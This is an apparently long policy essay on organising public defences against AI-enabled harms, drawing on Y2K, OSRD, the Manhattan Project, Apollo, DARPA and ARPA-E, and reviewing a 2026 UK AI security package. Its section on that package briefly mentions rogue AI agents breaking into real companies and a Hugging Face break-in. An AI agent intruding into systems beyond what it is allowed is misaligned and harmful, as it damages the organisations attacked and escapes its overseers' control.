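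The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide estimates went as high as $500 billion. When 2000 arrived, some Medicare payments were late, a spy satellite system worked less well for a time and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage, but no country suffered a serious disruption. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* recalls that television commentators quickly decided experts had duped the public.

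The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, makes the most careful case that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Quiggin had been a public sceptic before the event. Italy's official body for the problem first met only in February 1999, and Italy had no more trouble than Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion. Many small firms did nothing and reopened normally in January. The consultants Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin argues that since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, the best forecast for 2000 was also zero. Organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke, except for a few systems that had to run continuously. Quiggin calls this policy "fix on failure".

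Defenders of the programme reply that countries like Italy benefited from other people's work. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but automated tools later cut this to a few pennies, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts. Late starters also learned from others which equipment was safe, so they did not have to test it all again. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that patches distributed worldwide protected people who had not prepared. The Senate committee also found that many countries had done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, or had set their computers' clocks back. Firms and governments had little reason to report faults they could fix quietly.

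The Cooperation Center's own figures weaken part of the defence. It said that countries had spent roughly in proportion to their dependence on computers, but its spending index, which already adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, ranges from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Cheaper tools may explain part of this 159-fold difference, but probably not all of it.

In a survey before the date change, more than 70 per cent of American companies said they had already had Year 2000 faults, almost none of which the public had noticed. Officials took this as proof that the problem was widespread, while Quiggin took it as proof that companies could fix such faults as they appeared.

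Quiggin is most persuasive about the chips. Forecasters in late 1998 expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail, but tests a year later pointed to 0.001 per cent. Even when a chip failed, it often just gave managers a wrong date while the power stayed on. The argument is much weaker for old banking and payroll software, where the faults were real and cheap repair tools existed because somebody had started early. Waiting was a good policy for Italy only because other countries did not wait, which is the free-rider problem again. The calm in 1999 came after years of repairs, so it was a reason to stop expanding the programme but not evidence that nobody should have begun it.

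"Fix on failure" would also be riskier against AI-enabled attacks than against date faults, which appeared over months and were not designed to spread. An attacker can hit thousands of organisations at once on a holiday weekend, when too few technicians are available to help them all. The policy still makes sense for systems that people can do without for a week.

Quiggin's explanation of the overspending on Y2K applies directly to AI. Officials who recommended waiting would have been blamed for any breakdown and not thanked for the money they saved, while those who recommended checking everything were safe from blame, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Neither Australia nor the United States later compared the costs with the benefits, and Australia's final account of its programme was 17 pages long.

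The same argument could now arise about PHP. Eastern Eye reported that the British government took some websites offline as a precaution. Nobody knows what would have happened to them if they had stayed online.

### Measuring resilience without a disaster

A government can avoid some of this argument by measuring how well organisations cope with the faults, small attacks and drills they have anyway.

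| Measure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | What the result can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to patch | Developers release a fix | The owner installs it | The slowest owners |
| Time to detect | An intruder gets in | Staff notice | Intrusions that nobody ever finds |
| Time to restore | A service fails | It returns to an agreed level | How far the service fell |
| Exercise results | A drill begins | Staff restore the service or run out of time | Special preparation for the day |

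These measures are harder to collect than the figures governments tend to announce. For example, the British government says its two AI pilots helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, but that count doesn't show how long the flaws had been open, how serious they were or how many remain.

Averages can mislead as well. If nine hospitals install a patch in ten days and the tenth takes 1,000 days, the mean is 109 days, though no hospital took close to that time. The median is ten days and doesn't reflect the hospital that remained in danger. A better measure to publish would be the share of hospitals still exposed after two weeks, here 10 per cent.

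Time to restore should be reported alongside the total amount of service lost. If an attack cuts a hospital to 40 per cent of its normal work and it recovers steadily over ten days, it loses the equivalent of three full days of care. If paper records had kept it at 70 per cent on the first day, it would have lost only a day and a half, even though recovery still took ten days. The amount of care lost reflects both how well the hospital withstood the attack and how quickly it recovered.

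Realistic exercises are the best test of resilience short of a real disaster. One of the Cooperation Center's lessons was that contingency plans should be tested, not just written. The New Year of 2000 served as a huge drill. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 American states were on duty together for a single hazard, in direct contact with the federal emergency agency. A hospital could run a small drill by switching off one ward's records system for a morning without warning the staff, with a safety team standing by.

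The Center also found that national coordinators had predicted their own countries' results better than outsiders had. The Center was itself a coordinators' body and may have been inclined to praise them, but it plausibly explained that they knew everyone would see on 1 January whether they had been right. An AI-enabled attack has no such date, so a hospital that exaggerates its readiness may not be found out for years. Unannounced drills, with outsiders keeping the time, would restore some of the pressure to be accurate.

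None of these measures proves that a programme caused an improvement, because that requires a comparison with what happens without the programme. In 1999, governments could have copied a sample of systems that hadn't been repaired for Y2K, set their clocks forward and published what broke. This would have settled much of the later dispute over whether the repairs were needed, for very little money. A programme that gives hospitals new defences could choose by lottery which ones receive them first, then compare the two groups' drill results and how much patient care each group loses to ordinary ransomware over the following year. It would have to record how both groups were doing before the money arrived.

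## Central coordination of many research efforts

A government that has chosen its goals still has to decide who directs the work. The United States tried two arrangements between 1940 and 1943. A small office of civilian scientists coordinated research on dozens of military problems. When one of these, the atomic bomb, began to look feasible, the Army put a single officer in charge of building it.

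### How OSRD worked

On 12 June 1940, as France was falling to Germany, the engineer Vannevar Bush brought President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of scientists to work on new weapons. Roosevelt approved it, and the National Defense Research Committee first met on 2 July. It had eight members, including the presidents of Harvard and MIT and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how this committee grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

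The committee decided at that first meeting to pay universities and companies for research instead of setting up its own laboratories. The US government had rarely done this outside agriculture, but contracts let work start wherever the right people and equipment already were. The committee signed more than 200 in its first year. However, it could not develop an invention into something soldiers could use, and it had no medical programme. In June 1941 Roosevelt placed it inside a new agency, OSRD, which could do both kinds of work. Bush ran OSRD and had direct access to the President, though he used it sparingly.

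OSRD's weapons branch eventually had 19 divisions, on subjects such as radar, explosives and submarine warfare, with a scientist in charge of each. A typical project went through four steps:

1. An OSRD scientist, a military officer or an Allied government suggested a problem.
2. The section that dealt with the subject drew up a plan with a cost, a duration and possible contractors.
3. The committee voted on the plan at its weekly meeting.
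4. Bush made the final decision.

Bush could also approve urgent requests on the spot. He later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began in the sections, where specialists met officers who knew the problem from the field. The centre mostly chose among ideas from the sections. The medical branch worked more like a modern grant agency. Laboratories proposed projects, panels of outside experts graded them, and the branch usually followed the grades.

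Bush's first condition for any project was that it help win the war. He ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets, for example, because it was more likely to be ready in time. For the same reason, OSRD paid for little basic research.

The centre also decided how widely to spread the work on each problem. Radar research went mostly to one laboratory at MIT, which grew to nearly 4,000 people, because the parts of a radar set have to work together. OSRD rejected a proposal to divide the laboratory among several universities. The search for a malaria drug was easier to divide, since chemists can test compounds independently. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds, and more than 100 firms and institutions contributed to a shared survey of the results. Firms could submit compounds in confidence, which made them more willing to take part but annoyed Bush, who wanted them to share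 more.

Coordination sometimes achieved a lot without much research money. Drug companies were reluctant to work on making penicillin from mould, so OSRD brought rival firms together, passed information between them and negotiated waivers from competition law. The companies paid for their own development work, and other agencies later helped them build factories. By June 1945 they were making nearly 650 billion units a month, enough for about 650,000 patients.

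At its peak OSRD had 850 full-time paid employees and about 1,500 staff in all. It spent $536 million, over $9 billion in 2022 money, on more than 2,500 contracts, although Gross and Sampat put the number at over 2,200 in a shorter article. About 40 per cent of the money went to MIT and the California Institute of Technology. Other universities would have complained loudly about that in peacetime, but OSRD put speed and quality ahead of fairness.

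The system had plenty of friction. The Naval Research Laboratory saw Bush's committee as a competitor, and Bush had to win over other naval offices to get round it. Two OSRD divisions both wanted to run the work on radar-guided guns. One such dispute ended in a joint venture, and Bush settled another himself. The military officers assigned to OSRD's projects also changed jobs too often. There may have been more trouble than the record suggests, because much of the evidence comes from people who ran OSRD and, as Gross and Sampat warn, had their own reasons for wanting later generations to admire it.

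### Why it closed

Bush had always meant OSRD to be temporary, and it closed at the end of 1947. Its job was done, and many of its scientists wanted to return to their own research. Bush was also wary of letting the government direct science in peacetime. His 1945 report to the President, *Science, The Endless Frontier*, proposed a single new agency to fund basic research and warned against using wartime methods in peacetime without great care.

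While Congress debated the proposal for five years, the Atomic Energy Commission took charge of nuclear research, the National Institutes of Health took over OSRD's medical projects, and the armed services took over weapons research. These agencies had permanent staff and their own budgets, so they could support work that took decades. They also kept some of OSRD's contract terms. But no one was still responsible for comparing all the problems and moving scientists from less urgent problems to more urgent ones.

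Closing OSRD was probably right, because few voters would have accepted an agency that gave 40 per cent of its money to two universities after the emergency. But the government could have kept a small office to maintain OSRD's most useful tools, such as the register of the country's laboratories, staff and equipment that it used to find contractors quickly. Bush's committee had to compile this register, known to insiders as "the Bible", from scratch in the summer of 1940.

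### General Groves and the Apollo office

OSRD ran the early atomic research, and by 1942 it was supporting five methods of making material for a bomb. The Army gave Brigadier General Leslie Groves command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and OSRD handed over its remaining atomic work on 1 May 1943. Groves turned the research groups into what Gross and Sampat, following the historian Richard Hewlett, call an engineering and production effort, and brought in industrial companies to run the production sites.

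Groves had far more power over the bomb programme than Bush had over any OSRD project. He chose the sites and the builders, controlled security and could claim scarce materials ahead of almost every other war programme. A small committee chaired by Bush supervised him. Because Groves controlled all the plants, he could also change how they worked together. By 1945 none of the three methods of enriching uranium was working well enough alone, so his organisation ran them in sequence. The first plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to about 0.9 per cent, the second took it to about 23 per cent, and the third enriched it enough for a bomb. If three separate agencies had owned the plants, each would have had a reason to insist that its own method could do the whole job.

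A single command can miss good work going on outside it. The Naval Research Laboratory had been developing the first of those three methods for years, but Groves's project made little use of it until mid-1944, after the physicist Robert Oppenheimer pointed out that even slightly enriched uranium would speed up the other plants.

Apollo, by contrast, had to coordinate large NASA field centres that already had strong leaders. The centre in Houston was responsible for the spacecraft, the one in Huntsville for the rocket and the one in Florida for the launch. If engineers in Houston made the spacecraft heavier, those in Huntsville needed to know, because the rocket might not lift it. From 1963 George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, built up a central programme office in Washington to manage these dependencies. He recruited Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run a missile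 programme. Each field centre had an Apollo office organised in the same way as the one in Washington, so that an engineer responsible for testing, for example, had a counterpart at every level. Nobody could make a significant change to the design until a board had checked how it would affect the other parts and the schedule.

The central office could also overrule a field centre. The rocket team in Huntsville wanted to test the Saturn V one stage at a time, but Mueller ordered them to fly the whole rocket on the first attempt. That flight succeeded in November 1967, and the third Saturn V took astronauts around the Moon 13 months later. Central management did not guarantee safety. At the end of 1965, Phillips had severely criticised the company building the spacecraft, but in January 1967 a fire in one of its capsules killed three astronauts during a ground test.

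| Structure | What the centre controlled | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | Which problems to study, and who studied them | Many separate problems with unknown solutions | Depends on users and rival agencies cooperating |
| Groves's command | Sites, builders, materials, schedule and security | Building one thing fast once the basic science is known | Can overlook work done elsewhere |
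| Apollo programme office | Specifications, design changes and schedule | One system with many parts that must fit together | Needs a design that stays fairly stable |

Defence against AI-enabled harms includes work of all three kinds. Hospitals, power grids and banks have different equipment and weaknesses, so finding better ways to protect them resembles OSRD's work. A national network for detecting new pathogens is more like Apollo. Its sampling sites, laboratories and computers have to exchange data in the same format, so someone must have the authority to reject changes that would prevent this. A factory that has to produce a new vaccine in 100 days might benefit from a manager like Groves. Work on the atomic bomb began under OSRD and moved to the Army once construction became the main difficulty, and a modern programme could likewise change its structure as the work progressed.

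### The case for OSRD as the model

People who want a large research programme usually cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD is often the better comparison. They agree with the science policy scholars David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin, who argued in 2010 that those two projects were poor models for research on climate change, partly because each had a single government customer. OSRD had dozens of goals and several customers, including Allied governments. It also had to persuade soldiers to change how they worked, since radar was useless without trained operators and new tactics.

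Gross and Sampat's main modern example is COVID-19. The Manhattan Project directly inspired Operation Warp Speed, the successful US vaccine programme. But doctors also needed treatments and better ways of managing patients, schools needed to know how to open safely, and health officials needed tests and contact tracing. Gross and Sampat complain that "there was no Warp Speed" for any of these. Many researchers worked on the same topics and neglected others. They published a large number of early results, and no central body sorted the good evidence from the bad.

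That criticism is partly unfair. Warp Speed also bought antibody treatments, and the National Institutes of Health ran a separate $1.5 billion programme to develop tests. Warp Speed's narrow aim may also have helped it succeed, because its managers did not have to split their attention between vaccines and school ventilation. The criticism is more convincing for treatments that doctors already had. A single British trial, RECOVERY, enrolled patients at hospitals across the country under the same rules. Within about 100 days it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hundreds of small, separate trials elsewhere had too few patients to answer such questions.

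Gross and Sampat suggest that governments prepare emergency research contracts at existing agencies, or create an independent agency that they activate only in a crisis. They also admit several limits to the comparison with OSRD:

- Private companies and individuals would have to put many of the solutions into practice, and nobody can order them to.
- Pandemics and climate change need more international cooperation than the wartime Allies did.
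- Politics is more divided than it was during the war.
- Thousands of firms and nearly 300 American universities now do serious research, so a central office would find it harder to know who can do what.

The first limit is probably the most serious for AI. OSRD's main users were the Army and the Navy, which could order their people to use a new device. An OSRD for cyber defence could choose good problems and find good researchers and still have little effect on small businesses, as the slow installation of the PHP patch suggests. It would do better with public hospitals, because the government already pays for them and can set their rules.

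A central office can also choose the wrong priorities. If its director thinks attacks on banks are the main danger but attacks on water companies cause the real damage, every team may be working on the wrong problem. OSRD reduced this risk by taking proposals from many sources and supporting competing approaches to its hardest problems. Agreeing on priorities was also relatively easy in wartime, because everyone had the same enemy and soon learned from the battlefield what worked.

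### Britain's package, body by body

Britain's Chancellor, John Healey, announced money for AI security on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security items totalling £415 million. The Budget added a fifth, the National Agentic Security Unit, according to Professional Security. That brings the total to £455 million. *Budget Bytes*, by the trade association techUK, leaves the unit out of its highlights and still puts the security spending at "£415m+".

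| Item | Money | Stated job | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m, including £100m for the AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL) | Detect biological threats and develop countermeasures | AIBL, with several public agencies |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120m | Test AI models and develop technical standards | Central government |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m for a first phase | Use AI agents to defend against cyberattacks | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced it |
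| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Find vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy | NCSC |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents | Unclear |

The Budget also included £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. This may overlap with the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, so adding it to the total could count the same money twice.

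AIBL is the most unusual of these bodies. The Cabinet Office describes it as an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, and compares its staffing and autonomy to AISI's, although AISI is part of the government and AIBL will not be. The announcement does not specify AIBL's legal form. Many British non-profits are companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders, and many are also charities, whose trustees must pursue the charity's stated purposes. AIBL's legal form will help determine who can appoint or dismiss its board, and whether a minister could redirect its work in an emergency, as Roosevelt could have redirected Bush's.

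Independence also has advantages. A non-profit can pay and hire more flexibly than a ministry, and it can accept donations, which the government wants AIBL to do. AIBL will also receive model credits and technical help from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that when ministers announced the lab, it had no named director, site or start date, and the government had not said how many years the £100 million would cover. The funding would come to £50 million a year over two years, but only £10 million a year over ten.

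The other £65 million for biosecurity will pay for stronger surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens. The UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory will work with AIBL on the wider initiative. These public bodies deal with human disease, animal and plant disease, and weapons, respectively. Someone will have to decide which pathogens to prioritise when the three disagree.

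AISI is the most established of the five. It received £240 million in the government's 2025 spending plans, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so another £120 million is a substantial increase. It was then a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where the government had been gathering related work. In June 2025, DSIT also took on responsibility for the cyber resilience of public services, according to its annual report. A new administration disbanded DSIT in July 2026. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported pressure on ministers to clarify their funding and strategy for AI and science. Reorganising departments may eventually help, but it takes up officials' time, and this reorganisation came just as AI agents were breaking into real companies.

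AISI also depends on the US government for early access to American models. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had since worked with the White House to keep its early access. An extra £120 million would achieve much less if AISI could test models only after their release.

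The National Cyber Shield is the most ambitious technically. SecurityWeek describes teams of AI agents that would attack systems to find their weaknesses, repair them automatically and contain intruders, across government and private organisations. £25 million of the £60 million is for a fund to support British AI and security companies. The government will also plan a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out such tools under a regulator's supervision. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) points out that the government has not said when the tools will be in use or how far they will act without human approval. An agent that automatically repaired a hospital's software could also break it, so the hospital would need to know who was responsible.

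The vulnerability centre overlaps with the Shield, since both will look for flaws. The overlap may not matter much if the NCSC runs both and passes the centre's findings to the Shield for repair. It would be a problem if the centre measured its success by the number of flaws it found, because repairs already lag behind discoveries.

The agentic security unit has an obvious purpose after the Hugging Face break-in, but several bodies could claim responsibility for the same incident. AISI has experts on how models behave, the NCSC handles cyberattacks, and the police investigate crimes. If a rogue agent entered a hospital's network, the hospital would need one number to call. The government could publish which body leads and test the arrangement in a drill before hiring anyone.

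### Who chooses between them?

The October announcements did not name anyone with the power to move money or staff between the five items. The Chancellor, the AI minister and the security minister all put their names to the Treasury statement, while the Cabinet Office introduced AIBL. Separately, in April 2026 the UK Government (2026) had promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the summer and £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, some of it through DSIT, which ministers disbanded three months later.

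A made-up example shows why the power to move money matters. Suppose the vulnerability centre finds 10,000 serious flaws in its first year, but the owners of the affected systems repair only 2,000. Spending another £10 million on searching might uncover 2,000 more flaws, while spending it on repairs might fix 3,000 known ones. Repairs would be the better choice, but the centre's director has no reason to give up £10 million, and the people who do the repairs may work for a different department. OSRD's committee met every week to make choices like this.

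Similar choices arise between fields. If AISI found that a new model could help design a dangerous virus, AIBL might need to change its research plans within days, and the health agency might need to look for different signs of an outbreak. The bodies could arrange this informally, which might work well if they had good personal relations. Bush's committee also relied on trust between people who already knew one another, but someone still had to decide when they disagreed.

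Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister for AI, made a blunter version of this criticism, calling the plans a "shopping list of projects", according to The News International's *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics*. His fuller statement in Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* shows that he did not object to most of the items on the list. He wanted stronger cybersecurity and biosecurity and a leading AISI with early access to models. His main worry was that closer alignment with European Union rules might cut Britain off from American technology. He also wanted the government to reduce burdens on business.

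Spencer was right that the package lacks an order of priority, but a list of projects is not a mistake in itself. OSRD had a much longer one, but it was more than a list because a few people who understood the science and met the users regularly could add projects, stop them and settle disputes. Some of the criticism also came from the government's own side, including from the Labour MP Liz Kendall, who wrote in *Prepare or decline* on 30 November that AI needed to be a top priority for the government and had not been one so far.

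Britain could fix this without a large new agency. A board with perhaps 20 scientific staff, and members from the NCSC, the health agencies and the organisations that need protection, could review the whole portfolio every month. With authority to redirect a tenth of the £455 million, it could move £45.5 million to whatever had become most urgent. A committee of ministers could provide that authority, but it would also need such a staff, because ministers rarely have time to compare research projects. Directors would object that a board might take money from long-term work whenever a new threat made the news, but limiting it to a tenth would give them some protection.

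### The Super Intelligence Force

US President Trump announced in a social media post on 4 October 2026 that a new Super Intelligence Force would coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead in "Super Intelligence", his administration's new name for AI. The force will deal with technology companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and public-interest groups, according to The News International's *‘Super Intelligence Force’* (2026). Senior officials will lead it and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

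Like OSRD, the Force has direct access to the President. Judging by the October announcements, none of the British bodies has such access to the Prime Minister. Direct access could help a great deal if, for instance, the Pentagon and the health department disagreed about who should get scarce computing power. The announcement is brief, but that doesn't count against the Force, since Bush's proposal was only a page long.

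However, Bush's committee existed to produce research for the armed forces, while the Force exists to keep the United States ahead in AI. The committee had scientists in charge and money to spend from the start, but The News International mentions neither a research budget nor a scientific staff for the Force. Leading in AI can also conflict with defending against it. A new model might strengthen America's position while making its hospitals easier to attack, and a body whose main task is to stay ahead would be under pressure to favour release. To have the Force do OSRD's job for AI threats, Congress could give it a separate defensive mission, money for contracts and a chief scientist who could take a disagreement to the President.

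## Programme managers, parallel projects and early stopping

Each research programme needs someone to run it, choose its projects and notice when they are failing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gives this job to a programme manager, a fixed-term official who also designs the programme and can end its projects. The US Department of Energy copied the arrangement in 2009 when it set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency – Energy (ARPA-E). Britain later did the same with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

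### How a DARPA programme runs

A typical programme goes through six steps:

1. DARPA hires an expert from a university, a company or the armed forces, usually for three to five years.
2. The new manager looks for a problem that other funders neglect and turns it into a technical aim that somebody can test. DARPA's leaders approve the aim and a budget.
3. The manager invites proposals and takes advice from reviewers, but doesn't have to fund the ones they score highest.
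4. Several teams start work, often on different methods, and each agrees to milestones with dates.
5. The manager follows the work closely and can add money, change a target or drop a team that falls behind.
6. The programme ends after a few years, and the armed forces or a company take over anything useful.

In 2012, the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher started a DARPA programme called HACMS to find out whether mathematical proofs could protect vehicles from hackers. Some teams rebuilt the operating software and others the flight controls, while a separate red team tried to break in. At the start, the red team easily took over a small drone. Eighteen months later, it couldn't break into the rebuilt version even with the full source code. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that software with such proofs also withstood attacks on larger vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

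A manager who will leave in a few years has little to gain from continuing a weak project. But when the manager leaves, the programme may lose the person who understands it best. Fisher left DARPA before HACMS ended, and other managers finished it.

### Where the model fits

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argue that the model suits only some research. The work should have a practical mission, because a manager can't judge whether a project is falling behind unless it has a goal.

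The technology should also be young, with a lot of room to improve. Most technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limits, so a graph of their progress is shaped like an S. Azoulay and colleagues think the model works best near the bottom of the S, where a few million pounds can show whether an idea deserves more funding. Near the top, companies usually know what to do next and can pay for it themselves.

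The last condition is that something is stopping good ideas from reaching the people who could develop them. Investors may not understand the technology, for instance, or the researchers who need to work together may never have met.

Azoulay and colleagues also think the agency must be able to hire outside normal civil service rules and must give its managers authority over the design of the programme, the choice of projects and what happens to those projects afterwards. An agency that hired excellent managers but made a committee approve each of their decisions would have adopted only part of the model.

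AI tools that write security proofs fit these conditions well. The technology is young, a red team can test the result, and few owners of old software would pay for a proof. Getting hospitals to install patches is a poor fit because the main obstacles are not technical. The model also does not guarantee success, as DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative showed.

### Evidence from ARPA-E

ARPA-E gave Goldstein and Kearney access to its internal records, and in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024) they found that its managers tended to choose proposals on which reviewers disagreed. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 5, 5 and 1 out of 5 and another 4, 4 and 3. Both average about 3.7, so a panel that ranked proposals by their average would treat them as equal. An ARPA-E manager would be more likely to pick the first, because its reviewers disagreed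 more.

Choosing risky projects makes more sense if the manager can stop them cheaply. *Know when to fold ’em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes a manager's powers as options to abandon, shrink or expand a project. It found that managers changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. A struggling team was therefore more likely to lose money or time than a successful one was to gain it.

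Goldstein and Kearney also compared projects whose budgets had been cut with projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. For example, a project that started with $3 million and lost $1 million would be compared with one that had $2 million throughout. The cut projects were less likely to produce short-term results. This suggests that managers were cutting weaker projects, although losing a third of its budget could also make a good team less productive.

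The best evidence on whether ARPA-E helps companies comes from *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020). The study covers 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010, 25 of which received ARPA-E awards in 2010. The comparison groups included companies that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, and companies with grants from the Department of Energy's renewable energy office, which manages projects less actively.

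Goldstein and colleagues recorded the patents each company filed from 2011 to 2014, the venture capital it raised up to 2017, and whether it had survived, been bought or gone public by 2019. They adjusted for each company's age, field, and earlier patents and investment.

| Companies | Patents | Business results |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E winners | About twice the rate of similar companies | No clear difference from similar companies |
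| Encouraged but rejected applicants | No clear difference | Much worse, with about a tenth of the venture capital |
| Renewable energy office grantees | No clear difference | More venture capital, otherwise similar |

The patent result is fairly strong for such a small sample. The plausible range is 1.5 to 3.2 times the normal rate, and companies with ordinary government grants had no such advantage, so money alone probably doesn't explain it. But patents are a generous measure of ARPA-E's success, because the agency celebrates them and its managers may have encouraged companies to file more.

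The comparison with rejected applicants looks even better for ARPA-E but is harder to interpret. Before 2010, 56 per cent of the winners had raised venture capital, against 18 per cent of the rejected companies. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for this, but they couldn't adjust for everything a good manager might notice, such as a talented engineer or a better design. They acknowledge that ARPA-E may have improved its companies, picked better ones, or both. A lottery among applicants of similar quality would separate these explanations.

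The finding that ARPA-E companies had no business advantage over similar companies is also uncertain, because the data are consistent with their raising anything from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much venture capital. An ARPA-E spokesperson told Physics Today that the study had left out start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored. In the same article, Goldstein argued that it was useful to know that high-risk projects had not done worse than safer ones.

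ARPA-E may also have helped companies invent things but been unable to help them much with selling. More than half of the companies in the dataset were manufacturers, which need a lot of money to build a first full-scale plant. The Pentagon may buy what DARPA develops, but ARPA-E's companies, like most makers of cyber defences, have to win over many separate buyers. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) was similarly cautious about the agency's strong managers and active style, concluding that "their presence does not ensure success".

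### Five routes to a bomb

Stopping a project is easier when another one might still reach the goal. In May 1942 the scientists in charge of the American atomic programme had five ways of making material for a bomb and could not tell which would work first. Three of them separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, which is slightly heavier:

- Gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through barriers with tiny holes, which the lighter atoms passed through a little faster.
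- Centrifuges spun the gas so that the heavier atoms moved outwards.
- Electromagnetic separation used magnets to bend beams of charged atoms, with the lighter ones bending more.

The other two used a nuclear reactor to turn uranium into plutonium. One design slowed the neutrons with graphite and the other with heavy water. The scientists recommended working on all five because they thought Germany might be ahead and that a wrong choice could delay them by months.

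The Manhattan Project's leaders soon concentrated on three of their five methods for producing fissile material. In November 1942 they dropped the centrifuge, which had serious mechanical problems. In December a graphite reactor in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, and heavy water became a small backup. By the end of 1945 the government had spent about $512 million on gaseous diffusion, $478 million on electromagnetic separation and $390 million on the plutonium works.

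Some of this spending was duplication, and most of the electromagnetic plant closed within two years of the war's end. But no one could have known in 1942 which plant to leave out. The gaseous diffusion plant nearly failed because engineers struggled to make a barrier that could survive the corrosive gas.

A second pair of rival approaches, two bomb designs, saved the plutonium route. The simpler design fired one piece of material into another, like a gun. In 1944 scientists discovered that plutonium from a reactor would start reacting too early in such a bomb and blow it apart before most of the material could react. Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun in July and moved most of the laboratory to implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives. A small group had been working on implosion since 1943.

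Stopping early can also discard a good idea. Centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium because they use much less electricity. Dropping them in 1942 was still reasonable, since the aim was to build a bomb within a few years, not to find the cheapest long-term method of enrichment.

### What several projects buy

Suppose a programme has four independent projects, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. Each has a 70 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 76 per cent.

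This estimate is too optimistic if the projects can fail for the same reason. Suppose all four rest on an assumption that has a 60 per cent chance of being true. If it is false, every project fails, and if it is true, each has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Any single project still has a 30 per cent chance overall (0.6 × 0.5), but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 56 per cent.

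| Number of projects | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 56% |
| 8 | 94% | 60% |

Going from four projects to eight raises the chance of at least one success by 18 percentage points if the projects are independent, but by less than four if they all rely on the same assumption. In the second case, a manager would do better to look for projects that rely on a different assumption. If two of the four projects relied on one assumption and two on another, with each assumption independently 60 per cent likely to be true, the chance of at least one success would be about 70 per cent.

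Testing the shared assumption first can save a lot of money. If the four projects cost £10 million each and a £2 million experiment could settle the assumption beforehand, the expected cost would fall from £40 million to £26 million, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the manager would cancel all four. The chance of success would stay at 56 per cent. The Chicago reactor was a similar test for plutonium, showing that a chain reaction worked before the government built the full-size reactors.

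Early stopping also helps when the manager's judgement is imperfect. Suppose each independent project costs £2 million in its first year and £8 million afterwards. After the first year, the manager correctly ends 80 per cent of the projects that would have failed, but wrongly ends 20 per cent of those that would have succeeded. On average 38 per cent of projects continue, so the average cost per project falls from £10 million to about £5 million. The original £40 million is then enough to start about eight projects instead of four, and the chance of at least one success rises from 76 to 89 per cent.

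The gain depends on finding eight good, independent ideas, which may be impossible in a small field. It also depends on the first year's results showing which projects are worth continuing. A vaccine team can find out fairly early whether its vaccine produces antibodies in animals, but a theorist working on how AI models reason may have nothing to show after a year and still be on the right track.

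### Safeguarded AI

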